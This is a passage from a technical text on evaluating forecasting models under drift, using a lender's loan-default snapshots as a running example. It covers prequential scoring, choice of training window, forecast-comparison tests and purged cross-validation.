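The lender could shorten its test periods from three snapshots to one, and then to a single record. It would then predict each record, score the prediction, and train on that record before going on to the next. This is called test-then-train or prequential evaluation, and it is the usual way to test models on data streams, in which records arrive continuously. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) describes a version that uses blocks of records and can have a growing window, a sliding window or a gap. This block version is the same as the lender's schedules.

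The score after i records is the plain average of the losses e(1) to e(i), where e(k) is the loss on record k from a model trained on records 1 to k − 1. Every record is used first for testing and then for training. But the average includes losses from when the model had trained on almost no data, and it is slow to reflect later changes in the loss.

Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of its first 1,000 records and on 10% of the next 9,000. Then conditions change and it is wrong on 40% of new records. After 500 of these, its average error over all records is (300 + 900 + 200)/10,500, or 13%, barely above the 12% before the change. Analysts therefore give older records less weight in the average, or none. With a sliding window over the last 1,000 records, the error is (50 + 200)/1,000, or 25%. With a fading factor α, each new record gets a weight of 1 − α and the analyst multiplies all older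 weights by α. For α = 0.999, the error is about 22%.

A fading average has a memory of about 1/(1 − α) records, which is 1,000 here. Prati and de Faria point out that the score over a sliding window jumps when an old burst of errors leaves the window, and that the analyst has to store every record in the window. The fading average changes smoothly and needs no stored records.

This sliding window covers past losses, while the sliding training window described earlier covers the records a model learns from. The two are chosen independently, so a model can learn from all history while the analyst reports only its last 1,000 losses.

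Many researchers test models on groups of records instead of one record at a time. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes a periodic holdout, which alternates between one window for training and one used only for testing. Old predictions don't affect the latest score, but the test windows are never used for training. *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020) instead tests and then trains on each chunk of records, partly because this doesn't penalize early mistakes and makes training times easier to measure. Chunks also allow scores such as AUC, which can't be calculated for a single loan because it compares defaulting loans with good ones. Amekoe and colleagues mention this advantage for fraud detection, where labels also arrive too irregularly for a record-by-record test.

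Plain test-then-train assumes that each label arrives before the next prediction. *When Does Oversampling Help?* drops this assumption by keeping a queue of records waiting for their labels. When a label arrives, the program first scores the prediction it made when the record arrived, then trains on the record. For the lender, snapshots 30 to 33 are in the queue at the end of month 33. The outcomes of snapshot 33 arrive in month 37. The lender then scores its month 33 forecasts, which came from a model trained on snapshots up to 29.

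Running the current model on the old inputs in month 37 and scoring the result would be a mistake, because by then the model has trained on snapshots up to 32, whose outcome months overlap those of snapshot 33. The 2021 survey describes continuous re-evaluation, a method that deliberately records such later forecasts along with the first one. The lender could use the later forecasts to see how much its forecasts improve as labels come in, but the loan officers had to act on the first.

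## Choosing a window and its length

The 24-month length of the lender's sliding window was an arbitrary choice, and a different length would have produced different models and scores. Old records help a model by averaging out noise, but they also harm it because they describe conditions that have since changed.

### Drift against noise

A simple forecasting problem shows both effects. Suppose an analyst observes one number per step, the sum of a mean and independent random noise with variance s². The mean rises by d at each step. To estimate the current mean, the analyst skips g records and averages the w records before them.

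The newest record in the average is g + 1 steps older than the target and the oldest is g + w steps older, so their average age is (w + 1)/2 + g. The mean has risen by d in each of those steps, which makes the estimate too low by d times the average age. This systematic error is the bias. Averaging w independent numbers also leaves noise with variance s²/w. The expected squared error of the estimate is the squared bias plus the variance:

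E(w) = d²((w + 1)/2 + g)² + s²/w

The table uses s = 1 and d = 0.01, so the mean takes 100 steps to move by one standard deviation of the noise.

| Window w | Squared bias (g = 0) | Variance | Error (g = 0) | Error (g = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.107 |
| 27 | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.057 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.085 | 0.101 |
| 200 | 1.010 | 0.005 | 1.015 | 1.076 |

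Without a gap, the best window is 27 records. Averaging all 200 records gives an error about 18 times as large. With a gap of 3, the best window is 25 records. If the mean doesn't drift, only the variance column matters, and averaging all 200 records gives a lower variance than averaging the last 27 (0.005 instead of 0.037).

When g = 0, the best window is approximately the cube root of 2s²/d², so its length is fairly insensitive to the inputs. If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is only four times as long. If each step brings eight times as many records, s² falls to an eighth and the best window covers half as many steps. A large lender can therefore use a shorter window than a small one facing the same drift. Small departures from the best length matter little, since any window from 20 to 35 records has an error of about 0.061 or less.

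The lender's default rate behaves much like this series. Suppose each snapshot has 500 loans, 3% of them default within 3 months, and the rate drifts by 0.02 percentage points a month. The noise in one snapshot's rate is then about 0.76 points. With a gap of 3, the formula gives a best window of 12 months. But the noise is correlated across snapshots, because each default counts in three successive ones. This roughly triples the variance of a long average and raises the best window to about 18 months.

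A real model estimates many quantities, so it needs more records than an average does. The best length also depends on the model. According to Li, complex models gain more from additional data than simple ones do at these sizes, so comparing models on a short window favours the simple ones. A lender that compares models on 12 months of data and then trains its choice on 36 months may have picked the wrong model.

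### Sudden breaks

Conditions can also change all at once, as when the lender loosens its credit rules. The obvious response is to discard everything from before the break, but this is often wrong. Suppose the mean jumps by b and the analyst has n records from after the jump. Adding m records from before it gives an error of

b²(m/(m + n))² + s²/(m + n)

Old records make up a share m/(m + n) of the average, and each is off by b. The error is smallest when that share is about s²/(2b²n). If this number is above 1, the error is smallest when the analyst uses all the old records. The table uses s = 1, with 10 new records and 190 old ones.

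| Size of the break | New records only | Best single window | All 200 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.072 (last 22) | 0.086 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.099 (last 11) | 0.908 |

Even training on the full history works better than training on only the 10 clean records when the break is small, but old records are nearly useless when the break is as large as the noise.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, proved similar results for regression models. Including records from before a break pays off when the break is small, when few records have accumulated since, and when the noise was smaller before the break than after it. The analyst rarely knows the date or size of a break, so they also compared five practical methods:

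- Estimate the date of the break and train only on later data.
- Estimate the date and size of the break and compute the best mix of old and new data.
- Hold out the last quarter of the data and choose the starting date that forecasts it best.
- Average the forecasts from many starting dates, weighting them by their past accuracy.
- Average those forecasts with equal weights.

The simulations used series of 100 to 200 values, with 5,000 runs for each type of break. Without a break, using all the data was best, but choosing the starting date on held-out data or averaging forecasts from different starting dates with equal weights reduced accuracy by only 2% or 3%. When the influence of each value on the next fell from 0.9 to 0.7, using all the data was the worst method, and these two methods did nearly as well as methods given the true date of the break. For large breaks, estimating the date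 worked better.

Computing the best mix, the method closest to the theory, generally did slightly worse than training only on data from after the estimated break. The calculation needs the date and size of the break, and both estimates were poor. For one small break at step 25, the average estimated date was step 16. When only the amount of noise changed, using all the data generally remained best.

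So a recent break is not enough reason to shorten the window. Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, found that a growing window often gave the most accurate forecasts of US output and inflation just after a break, when there were few records from after it.

### Seasons and rare outcomes

Old records are more useful when past conditions return. Suppose the lender's default rate is 5% at the November, December and January snapshots and 3% at the others. When it forecasts at the end of December, it can train on snapshots up to August. A 6-month window covers March to August and contains no winter, so the model forecasts 30 defaults per 1,000 loans when 50 occur. A 12-month window contains one winter and a 36-month window contains three, so with the longer window a model that uses the calendar month as an input has three times as many winter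 examples to learn from.

Windows of whole years also keep the mix of seasons constant. An 18-month window contains three to six winter snapshots, depending on when it ends, so its average default rate varies between 3.3% and 3.7% even when the seasonal pattern is the same every year.

Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, kept the training window fixed and compared three ways of weighting test rounds when choosing between models: counting all rounds equally, using only the latest round, and giving older rounds less weight at a rate fixed in advance. In fifty years of US earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education in 1983. Models chosen with equal weights were slow to reflect the change. Using only the latest round was best when the samples were large and worst when they were small. In sixteen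 years of flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons, and the latest round repeatedly favored a predictor that was about to stop working. Equal weights were best there with 250 or more flights a month. The declining weights were never the worst of the three.

Rare outcomes are also a reason to use a long window. If 1% of the lender's 500 loans default each month, a 12-month window contains about 60 distinct defaults and a 38-month window about 190. The random error in an estimated default rate is roughly 1/√60, or 13% of the rate, with the 12-month window and 7% with the 38-month window. Estimates for subgroups, such as loans with two late payments, are based on only a few cases.

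A short window may also leave out the conditions that matter most. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, notes that the short windows used during the financial crisis did not reflect earlier turbulence. A lender that trains a model only on calm years has no data on how its borrowers behave in a recession.

### Weighting old records less

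An analyst can keep old records but give them less weight by multiplying each record's loss during training by a weight that falls with the record's age. Most software allows this.

Under steady drift, weighting records by age improves only modestly on the best window. In the example with s = 1, d = 0.01 and no gap, the best weights that shrink by a constant percentage per step give an error of 0.057, the same as the best window. These weights halve about every 9 records. Weights that fall in a straight line to zero after 38 records give a slightly lower error, 0.052.

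Weighting helps more after a small break. With a break of 0.3 and 10 new records, the best single window has an error of 0.072. Using all 200 records but giving each old one about an eighteenth of the weight of a new one lowers the error to 0.049. A single window must either include an old record fully or drop it, but with small weights, the 190 old records reduce the noise without adding much bias. This calculation assumes the analyst knows the date and size of the break.

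According to research reported in the 2024 review, the best weights are close to exponential if the parameters often change by small amounts, which means that the weights shrink by a constant percentage with each step back in time. If the parameters jump rarely, the best weights are constant between jumps but differ from one period to another. The review also concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose a window or weights.

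Simple weights may be good enough. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) studies how to weight past data to get the smallest region that contains the next period's distribution with a given confidence. In that problem, a simple weighting scheme, once tuned, reaches at least 125/128 (about 98%) of the best possible value of the paper's criterion.

### What forecast comparison tests assume

Suppose the lender compares a 12-month and a 36-month window in a forward test, and the shorter one has the lower average loss. A significance test checks whether chance could explain the difference. The usual statistic divides the average difference in loss by its standard error, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. How to interpret the result depends on which of two questions the test addresses.

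For a series with mean 0.2 and noise variance 1, always forecasting 0 gives an expected squared error of 1 + 0.2² = 1.04, while forecasting the average of the last w values gives 1 + 1/w.

| Window w | Always forecast 0 | Average of last w | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 | 1.10 | Always 0 |
| 25 | 1.04 | 1.04 | Equal |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.01 | Average |

*Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability* (West, 1996) presents tests that compare models at their true parameters, the values that estimation would reach with unlimited data. In this comparison the averaging model is always better, because with the true mean of 0.2 its error would be 1.00. The tests suit a researcher who wants to know whether the mean differs from zero, but not a forecaster who has only ten values.

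Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, therefore test the whole forecasting method, including the model, its estimation method and the length of the training window. In the example, their test would compare the errors in the table at the forecaster's actual w. The lender's comparison of two windows for one model makes sense only in this framework. If the data are stationary, both windows estimate the same true parameters, so there is nothing to compare in West's framework.

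*Advances in Forecast Evaluation* (Clark and McCracken, 2011) compares the assumptions that the two approaches need. West assumes that the data are stationary and that both the training data and the test period grow without limit. Estimation error then shrinks, but it can still affect the standard error by an amount that depends on the schedule. When the training and test periods are equally long, the formula multiplies the variance due purely to estimation by 1 for a fixed window, 0.67 for a sliding one and 0.61 for a growing one. The fixed window has the largest factor because the error in its single estimate affects every forecast.

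West's formula also fails when one model contains the other and their forecasts are identical at the true parameters, because the loss difference then has no variance. In the example, this happens when the true mean is 0, since forecasting the true mean is then the same as always forecasting 0. Clark and McCracken describe other critical values for such pairs.

Giacomini and White allow the data to change over time and one model to contain the other. Their theory requires the training window to stay bounded while the number of test records grows, so estimation error never disappears. This rules out a growing window. Clark and McCracken add that the theory applies when the window is short relative to the test period, and that there is little evidence on how short it must be. The lender has a 24-month window and 12 test snapshots, which is far from meeting that condition.

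Giacomini and White also test whether information available today predicts which method will do better next. For example, an analyst might regress the difference between the methods' losses on its previous value. If the previous difference helps predict the next one, the analyst can use the regression to choose a method for the next period.

Their null hypothesis, that nothing known today helps to predict the better method, is very restrictive. In an earlier version of the paper, Giacomini and White (2003) prove that it holds under squared loss only if the two forecasts are always identical or the expected outcome always lies exactly halfway between them. If the lender's forecasts from the two windows were 2% and 4%, the true rate would have to be 3%, and it would have to be halfway between the forecasts at every other date too. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same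 Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, and McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, both examine when the hypothesis can hold, and McCracken stresses how unlikely this is. Failing to reject it therefore mostly means that the test had too little data to find a difference.

### Trying many windows and reporting the best

Researchers who forecast exchange rates have used windows of 93, 120 and 216 observations in monthly data and of 42, 45 and 59 in quarterly data, usually reporting results for only one window. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that a researcher may have tried several windows and reported the most favourable. Trying several windows inflates significance, because each one is another chance to get a large statistic by luck.

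They measured this on simulated series of 200 observations in which neither model was truly better. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of such series. When they tried every window from 30 to 170 observations and kept the most significant result, they found a difference in 17.5% to 25.3% of series, depending on the type of test. With only five windows, the rate was still above 13%. Five independent tests would find a difference in 23% of series, but the windows overlap, so their results tend to agree. The problem persisted in much longer series.

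Conversely, if one model is better only during part of the record, a single window chosen without any search may hide this because it is the wrong length.

Their remedy is to compute the statistic for every window from 15% to 85% of the record and judge the results together. When neither model is a special case of the other, one version compares the largest absolute value with 2.75 instead of 1.96. A statistic of 2.3 from the lender's best window would look significant on its own but fail this test. Another version compares the average absolute value with 1.74.

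Giacomini and White's framework needs a different correction. In the example with mean 0.2, the two methods are equally accurate only at a window of 25, so at every other window the test should find a difference given enough data. Rossi and Inoue therefore compare the smallest absolute test statistic across windows with the usual critical value of 1.96, and reject equal accuracy only if the test rejects it at every window.

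Correcting for a search over window lengths does not always weaken a result. With the usual 120-month window, a model based on interest rates beat a forecast of no change for the Canadian dollar and the Italian lira. The corrected test across many windows found much more evidence that such economic models can forecast exchange rates, mainly at shorter windows. Rossi and Inoue think this is because the relation between economic conditions and exchange rates is unstable. They also caution that trying many countries and models is itself a search.

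### Experiments that compare windows

Models trained on sliding windows tend to predict better in experiments where conditions change and only slightly worse elsewhere, provided the analyst chooses the window length from the data. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) tests a method for doing this on simulated series. Without instability, its forecast errors were close to those from the full sample. With a sudden break or a smooth change, the ratio of its error to the full-sample error was lower by at least 0.28. Because the changes were built into the simulations, these results show how much the method can reduce error, but not how often it would do so on real data.

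A model trained on a short window adapts quickly but may perform worse once conditions settle. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compares windows of 100 to 2,000 records for a neural network that flags unusual records in a stream. Before the data drifted, window length hardly mattered, mainly because the researchers had pretrained the network. Afterward, the model with a 2,000-record window recovered more slowly than the one with 100 but ended up more accurate. The model with a 1,000-record window was second in accuracy, clearly behind the one with 2,000, but adapted much faster. The researchers therefore combined models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 records.

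An experiment that compares short and long training windows after a change in the data can favour either one, depending on when it stops. If the test ends soon after the change, the short window performs better. The length of the test should depend on how often changes occur in actual use.

The window's length can also vary over time. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares each candidate window with all shorter ones and takes the longest recent window that shows no significant shift. If the lender's last 36 months differ significantly from its last 12 but its last 24 do not, the lender trains on the last 24. The window shortens after a break and lengthens again as new records accumulate. The method can miss a small shift, but small shifts also do the least harm, as the arithmetic on breaks shows.

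Forecasters can also switch between sliding and growing windows. Feng, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Out-of-sample volatility prediction*, forecast how strongly prices fluctuate with both, and at each step used whichever had recently been more accurate. The resulting forecasts were significantly better than those from either window alone or the average of the two. Switching worked because the better window tended to stay better for a while. Giacomini and White's conditional test is designed to detect this kind of predictability.

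The lender would find this harder. At the end of month 48, the latest snapshot it can score is 44, and its next model will be in use until month 51, so an advantage would have to last more than half a year to be useful. The lender can check this by simulating the switching rule in the forward test, basing each choice only on scores available at the time.

### Which window for which use

If a model will never be updated, the length of its training window matters less than how long it stays in use. Suppose a model trained on the drifting series with s = 1 and d = 0.01 is used for 100 steps. Its average squared error is 0.52 with a window of 27 and 0.48 with the best window, which is 13. Refitting at every step would reduce it to 0.06. Steady drift thus favours a somewhat shorter window, but a model used for years will also go through seasons and downturns, which favour a longer one. The analyst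 should test both lengths with a fixed window, from several starting dates and over the full intended period of use.

If the lender retrains on a schedule, a growing window is a sensible default, and the lender should switch to a sliding one only if it performs better in most test periods. Trying two or three lengths in whole years, such as 12, 24 and 36 months, is enough, because the error changes slowly near the best length. The lender should make this choice using only data from the training period, as with any other setting. The window should end at the last record with a known outcome. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a loan model each year from 2010 to 2018 after training it on the three preceding years, so the 2015 model is trained on loans issued in 2012 to 2014. If those loans run for three years, the outcomes of some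 2014 loans are known only in 2017, so a lender could not have trained this model at the start of 2015.

When drift is fast, reducing the delay can matter more than choosing the window. With s = 1 and d = 0.1, ten times the earlier drift, the best window for a gap of 3 is 4 records, and its error is 0.55. Removing the gap lowers the error to 0.29, with a best window of 6 records. The lender can't shorten its 3-month label horizon without changing what it predicts, but it could record outcomes sooner or retrain every month. It should also try weights that decline with age before cutting the window to a few months, since a very short window contains hardly any defaults.

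Scarce data favour a growing window. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, reports that most practitioners prefer it, especially for short series, and uses it partly for that reason. With a few dozen outcomes, noise is likely to cause more error than drift, and the test data will rarely include enough records to show that a shorter window is better. Using a simpler model, which needs fewer records, is then a safer way to handle drift than shortening the history.

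## How much of the record to test on

The lender tested every schedule above on snapshots 33 to 44, a year of predictions. It has final outcomes for only 44 snapshots, and its earliest model can't train on any snapshot in that year.

### A budget for forward tests

Li proved that every forward test faces this trade-off and expressed it as a budget. Let a be the size of the smallest training set in any round, as a share of the record, and let c be the share of the record that the test periods cover. In a forward test without a gap,

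a + c ≤ 1

The proof counts snapshots. If the earliest test snapshot is p, there are at most 45 − p test snapshots, since all of them lie between p and 44. The model that predicts snapshot p can train on at most the p − 1 snapshots before it. The number of test snapshots and the number of snapshots that model trains on therefore add up to at most 44, the whole record.

A gap reduces the total. The lender's model for snapshot p can train only on snapshots up to p − 4, so the two numbers add up to at most 41, and the limit becomes 1 − 3/44. The schedule with a growing window reaches this limit exactly, since 29/44 + 12/44 = 41/44, or about 0.93. For the lender's data, Li would deduct 4/44 instead of 3/44, because Li counts the distance in months rather than the snapshots skipped.

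The lender can spend the budget in different ways:

| Test snapshots | Number tested | Smallest training set | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–44 | 3 | 38 | 41 |
| 33–44 | 12 | 29 | 41 |
| 21–44 | 24 | 17 | 41 |
| 9–44 | 36 | 5 | 41 |

The 24-month sliding window uses less than the full budget (24 + 12 = 36) because it drops old records on purpose.

The budget counts only the smallest training set, so it is the same for one model tested on snapshots 33 to 44 and for four models retrained along the way, although retraining raises the average training set from 29 snapshots to 33.5. Li also gives a limit for this average. With no gap and m test periods of equal length that together cover a share c of the record, the average training share is at most 1 − c(m + 1)/(2m). If the test periods covered the whole record, the models would train on less than half of it on average.

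### Small training sets, short tests and untested conditions

A test with small training sets makes the model look worse than the one the lender will use, which can train on all 44 snapshots. A test on few snapshots gives a noisy score. Suppose the data are stationary and the expected loss of a model trained on n snapshots is 1 + 4/n, in units where unlimited data would give a loss of 1. The model that the lender will use then has an expected loss of 1.09. Suppose also that the average loss over k test snapshots has a standard error of 0.2/√k. With a growing window and retraining every three months, the errors are:

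| Snapshots tested | Loss overstated by | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.115 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0.065 |
| 15 | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.063 |
| 24 | 0.065 | 0.041 | 0.077 |
| 36 | 0.175 | 0.033 | 0.178 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Testing on anywhere from 12 to 18 snapshots is about equally good here, but no choice makes both errors small. If the lender could train on all 44 snapshots and also test on all of them, the error would be 0.030. Li proved that no forward test can reach this level when the data are stationary and the loss keeps falling with more training data.

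Real test sets are noisier than their size suggests because their outcome periods overlap. With 500 loans and 5 defaults a month, a test on three snapshots contains 45 records labelled "default". These come from only 25 defaults over five months, some of which are counted three times. The random error in the observed default rate is about 22% of the rate, whereas 45 separate defaults would give 15%. With 12 snapshots, the error is about 12%.

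Neither column of errors covers conditions absent from the test snapshots. The lender could have two possible histories that are identical on snapshots 33 to 44. If the model's loss on the other 32 snapshots were higher by Δ in one of them, the average loss over the whole record would differ by 32/44 of Δ. The lender's test results are the same in both histories, so any estimate based on them would be wrong by at least 0.36Δ in one of the two. Li's general formula for this minimum error is (1 − c)Δ/2, and no statistical method can reduce it.

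A test that ends before a recession doesn't show how the model would do in one, however many loans it includes. Similarly, if defaults peak in winter, a test that runs from March to August doesn't show how the model would do during the peak.

### The number and length of test periods

A test period should be as long as one trained model will stay in use, which is three months for the lender. A longer period would test the model on dates when it would already have been replaced. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* cites a 2000 review by Tashman that recommends testing over several periods. With a single cut between training and test data, anything unusual about that date affects the whole result.

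*KellyBoost* (2026), a paper on choosing share portfolios, matches its test periods closely to actual use. When comparing settings, it tests on single rows, 11 rows apart, because in practice the row to predict always comes immediately after the training data. For its final test, it spaces the decision dates 21 trading days apart, counting back from the newest usable row. Counting forward from the start could leave the last decision up to 20 rows out of date. The lender should likewise count back from snapshot 44, so that the last test period is 42–44. Counting forward from snapshot 32 would end the fourth period at 43 and leave the newest snapshot unused.

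The test periods together should cover at least one full year, so that each season appears, and two years if the record is long enough. With 44 snapshots, two years of testing leaves the first model only 17 to train on, less than a year and a half's worth. A lender with seven years of data would not have this problem. A lender with 44 snapshots could test on snapshots 33–44 for its main estimate and use the earlier periods only to check whether the model ever failed badly.

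The lender should report the score for each test period, along with the number of defaults in it, so that readers can judge whether a difference between periods might be chance. In the earlier grid, the models trained on the latest 24 months had AUCs of 0.78, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.77. Reporting only their average, 0.77, would hide the weak third period. With only 45 defaults among 1,500 records, a standard approximation puts the standard error of an AUC of 0.77 at about 0.04, and the overlap between outcomes makes it larger. The dip to 0.74 could therefore be chance.

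Real differences between periods can also be larger than the effect under study, as they were between the cutoff dates in Gurov's study of code survival. An average over the periods would then describe none of them well.

Some analysts use the separate scores from each test period to decide whether to accept a model. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026), on testing trading strategies, requires a strategy to pass in a majority of its test periods and rejects it if any single period is catastrophic. The veto makes sense if one terrible quarter could ruin the firm, because an average can hide such a quarter. The majority rule is weak with few periods. A worthless model with a 50% chance of passing each of four independent periods will pass at least three of them 31% of the time.

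Li recommends plotting each period's score against the size of its training set and extending the curve to the full record. In the invented example, the expected loss falls from 1.14 with 29 training snapshots to 1.11 with 38, and extending the curve gives 1.09 at 44. But the standard error of a three-snapshot period is 0.115, more than three times the improvement from 29 to 38 snapshots, so the lender could not detect this trend. If conditions drift, the curve also reflects how hard each period was to predict. It is more reliable to train models on random samples of different sizes from the same months and score them all on the same test period.

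### Training on later data as well

An analyst can exceed the budget by training on data from after the test period. Let f be the largest share of the record that any round uses for training and that lies after the round's first test record. Li's full inequality is

a + c ≤ 1 + f

Blocked cross-validation cuts the record into unbroken blocks and tests on each in turn, training on the rest. If the lender cuts its 44 snapshots into four blocks of 11, every model trains on 33 snapshots and every snapshot is used for testing, so a + c = 0.75 + 1. The model tested on the first block trains on 33 later snapshots, so f = 0.75 and the two sides are equal. Blocked cross-validation therefore uses no more later data than the size of its training sets and its coverage require.

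This later data can't all be far from the test records, because every snapshot in between has to be left out of training. If a model trains on 33 of the 44 snapshots, only 11 are left out, so the nearest later training record is at most 11 snapshots away from some test record. A wider gap would mean training on fewer snapshots.

Several methods remove the records next to the test block from the training data. In 1994 Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block cross-validation, which tests on one record at a time and leaves out the h records on each side of it. Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, proposed hv-block cross-validation, which replaces the single test record with a block of 2v + 1 records. With h = 3 and v = 1, the lender would test on snapshots 20–22, leave out 17–19 and 23–25, and train on the other 35. Moving the test block through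 the record one snapshot at a time would give 42 rounds.

Racine made the change to improve model selection. He showed that with h-block cross-validation, the probability of selecting the best model does not approach 1 as the record grows, because the method tends to choose models with needless inputs. A needless input adds a loss roughly proportional to 1/n for a training set of n records, which is too small to detect when the training set is large. Racine therefore let the test blocks grow much faster than the training sets, the reverse of usual practice.

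Zheng (2019), in *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD*, argues that there is a gap in Racine's argument that this works. Racine borrows a proof that requires every pair of records to appear together in the same number of test blocks. With ten records and test blocks of five, records 5 and 6 appear together four times, while records 1 and 10 never do. Zheng concludes that it is still unknown whether the method finds the best model as the sample grows. Racine's simulations support the method for large samples, so the objection is only to the proof. Zheng checked 64 later papers that cite Racine's and found that ten repeated the mistake and none pointed it out.

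Software can now leave out neighbouring observations to fit models as well as to test them. *Neighbourhood cross-validation for time series* (Miller, 2024) shows how to use this method in the R package mgcv to choose how smooth a fitted curve should be when nearby observations are correlated.

### Purging and embargo

López de Prado's 2018 book on machine learning in finance adapted these ideas to outcomes that take time to develop. Purging deletes training records whose outcome windows overlap those of the test block, and an embargo deletes a further stretch of records after the block. The gap therefore depends on the outcome windows and can be wider after the block than before it, whereas removing neighbours with a single h leaves the same gap on both sides.

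Suppose the lender tests on snapshots 12–22, whose outcomes cover months 13–25. Purging deletes snapshots 10, 11, 23 and 24 because their outcomes share some of those months. The lender should also delete snapshot 9, because its outcome isn't on file until month 13. Deleting snapshots 9–11 leaves the usual gap of 3 before the test block. An embargo of 6 snapshots would also delete 25–30, leaving 1–8 and 31–44 for training.

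Deleting this much is expensive when the record is short. Under Li's advice on distance, with the 6-month memory of the earlier example, the embargo would be about 15 snapshots. The table compares the options for the lender's four blocks:

| Scheme | Snapshots tested | Smallest training set | Most later data in any round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward test on 33–44, growing window | 12 | 29 | 0 |
| Blocked, nothing deleted | 44 | 33 | 33 |
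| Purged, embargo of 6 | 44 | 22 | 25 |
| Purged, embargo of 15 | 44 | 13 | 16 |

With the longer embargo, the round that tests on snapshots 12–22 can train only on 1–8 and 40–44, so the lender would be testing much weaker models than the one it will use. Li notes that purged cross-validation becomes impractical when the label horizon or the memory of the data is about as long as a block. The lender is already close to that point, with 11-month blocks and a memory of 6 months in this example.

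In *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data*, Karpman, Basu and Easley (2022) used trades in the shares of US financial firms to predict whether measures such as volatility would rise or fall over roughly the next four trading days. For some of their analyses, they divided the sample period into six intervals, tested on each in turn, and deleted five days of data on either side of it. Volatility is computed from the preceding four days, so each outcome depends on about eight days of trades. Deleting five days therefore leaves some overlap between the training and test data at the edges of each interval, though the affected records are a small share of a long interval.

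A purge leaves another link between the lender's training and test data. Suppose a loan leaves the snapshots once it defaults. A loan that appears in both snapshot 22 and snapshot 31 then cannot have defaulted in months 23 to 25. A flexible model that can identify the loan can learn from its later record that it was safe. An embargo would have to last as long as the loans themselves to prevent this. The lender can instead remove the tested loans from the later training data.

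### What an embargo can't remove

Li's bound, 2M·β(δ), justifies the embargo because it shrinks as the later data move away from the test record, but it gives little assurance about any particular test. For squared loss on a probability, M is 1. If β starts at 1 and falls by a factor of e every 6 months, an embargo of 18 months guarantees only that the expected loss shifts by at most 0.10, which is more than the entire loss of 0.029 for a model that always forecasts the average default rate of 3%. To guarantee a shift below 0.001, the lender would need an embargo of 46 months, longer than its whole record. The bound allows for the worst possible model, and the actual harm is usually much smaller. In Li's noise experiment, it disappeared after 14 steps. Li also proved a tighter version that depends on what the particular algorithm can exploit, but an analyst would rarely know this.

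Widening the gap between training and test data does not solve the problem of drift. Suppose the default rate rises from 2% to 6% at snapshot 23. A forward test on snapshots 23–33 starts with models trained only on data with the old rate, which forecast about 20 defaults per 1,000 loans when 60 occur. In purged cross-validation with an embargo of 6, the model for the same block also trains on snapshots 42–44, which have the new rate. If one of its inputs, such as the unemployment rate, changed at about the same time, it can forecast close to 60. An embargo of 9 would remove this advantage, but only by deleting every later snapshot, which leaves a forward test.

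Li therefore recommends purged cross-validation for comparing models when the data are credibly stationary, and a forward test with a growing training window when conditions may change or when the lender wants to state how well the model should perform in use. *KellyBoost* uses the two methods in this way. It chooses its settings on data from 2003 to 2012, deleting the rows that overlap each test row along with the 60 rows after it, and then measures performance once, in a forward test from 2013 to 2026.

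### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

A purely autoregressive model, which predicts the next value of a series from its own recent values, doesn't need any of these precautions if its errors are uncorrelated. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that standard cross-validation is valid for such models, even with shuffled records.

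Suppose each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus a new random shock, and a model predicts today's value from yesterday's. Neighbouring outcomes are strongly correlated, but once the model has used yesterday's value, only today's shock is left to predict, and it is independent of the other shocks. Training on the neighbours' outcomes therefore gives the model almost no unfair advantage on the test record. If the model left out an input that matters, its errors on neighbouring records would be correlated, and a neighbour's error would help to predict the error on the test record.

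Bergmeir and colleagues found that, in simulations and on real data, cross-validation compared favourably with forward tests and with a version of it that removes neighbouring records. Burman and Nolan (1992), in *Data-Dependent Estimation of Prediction Functions*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion for series in which, roughly, the model's errors can't be predicted from the past. Li treats the result as a case in which the records are dependent but the algorithm can't exploit the dependence.

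The lender doesn't meet the condition because one default counts at three successive snapshots, so the errors are correlated even for the best possible model. The same problem arises whenever an analyst makes a forecast at every step and each forecast looks more than one step ahead. The condition also assumes that the data are stationary.

An analyst can check part of the condition using the model's residuals, which are its errors on the data it was fitted to. An R function by Caceres and Hyndman, in *CVar {forecast}*, runs cross-validation with random or blocked groups and applies the Ljung–Box test for correlation between residuals at different distances in time. A significant result means that the cross-validated error may be too low and should not be used, according to Quantargo's copy of the function's documentation, *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*. A non-significant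 result is weaker evidence, because a short series may contain too little data to reveal the correlation, and the test does not check for drift.

Rabinowicz and Rosset offer a correction for squared loss that gives an unbiased estimate in many cases where correlation between records makes the ordinary estimate wrong. Even with this correction, the lender won't know what later conditions will be.

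### Comparisons on real series

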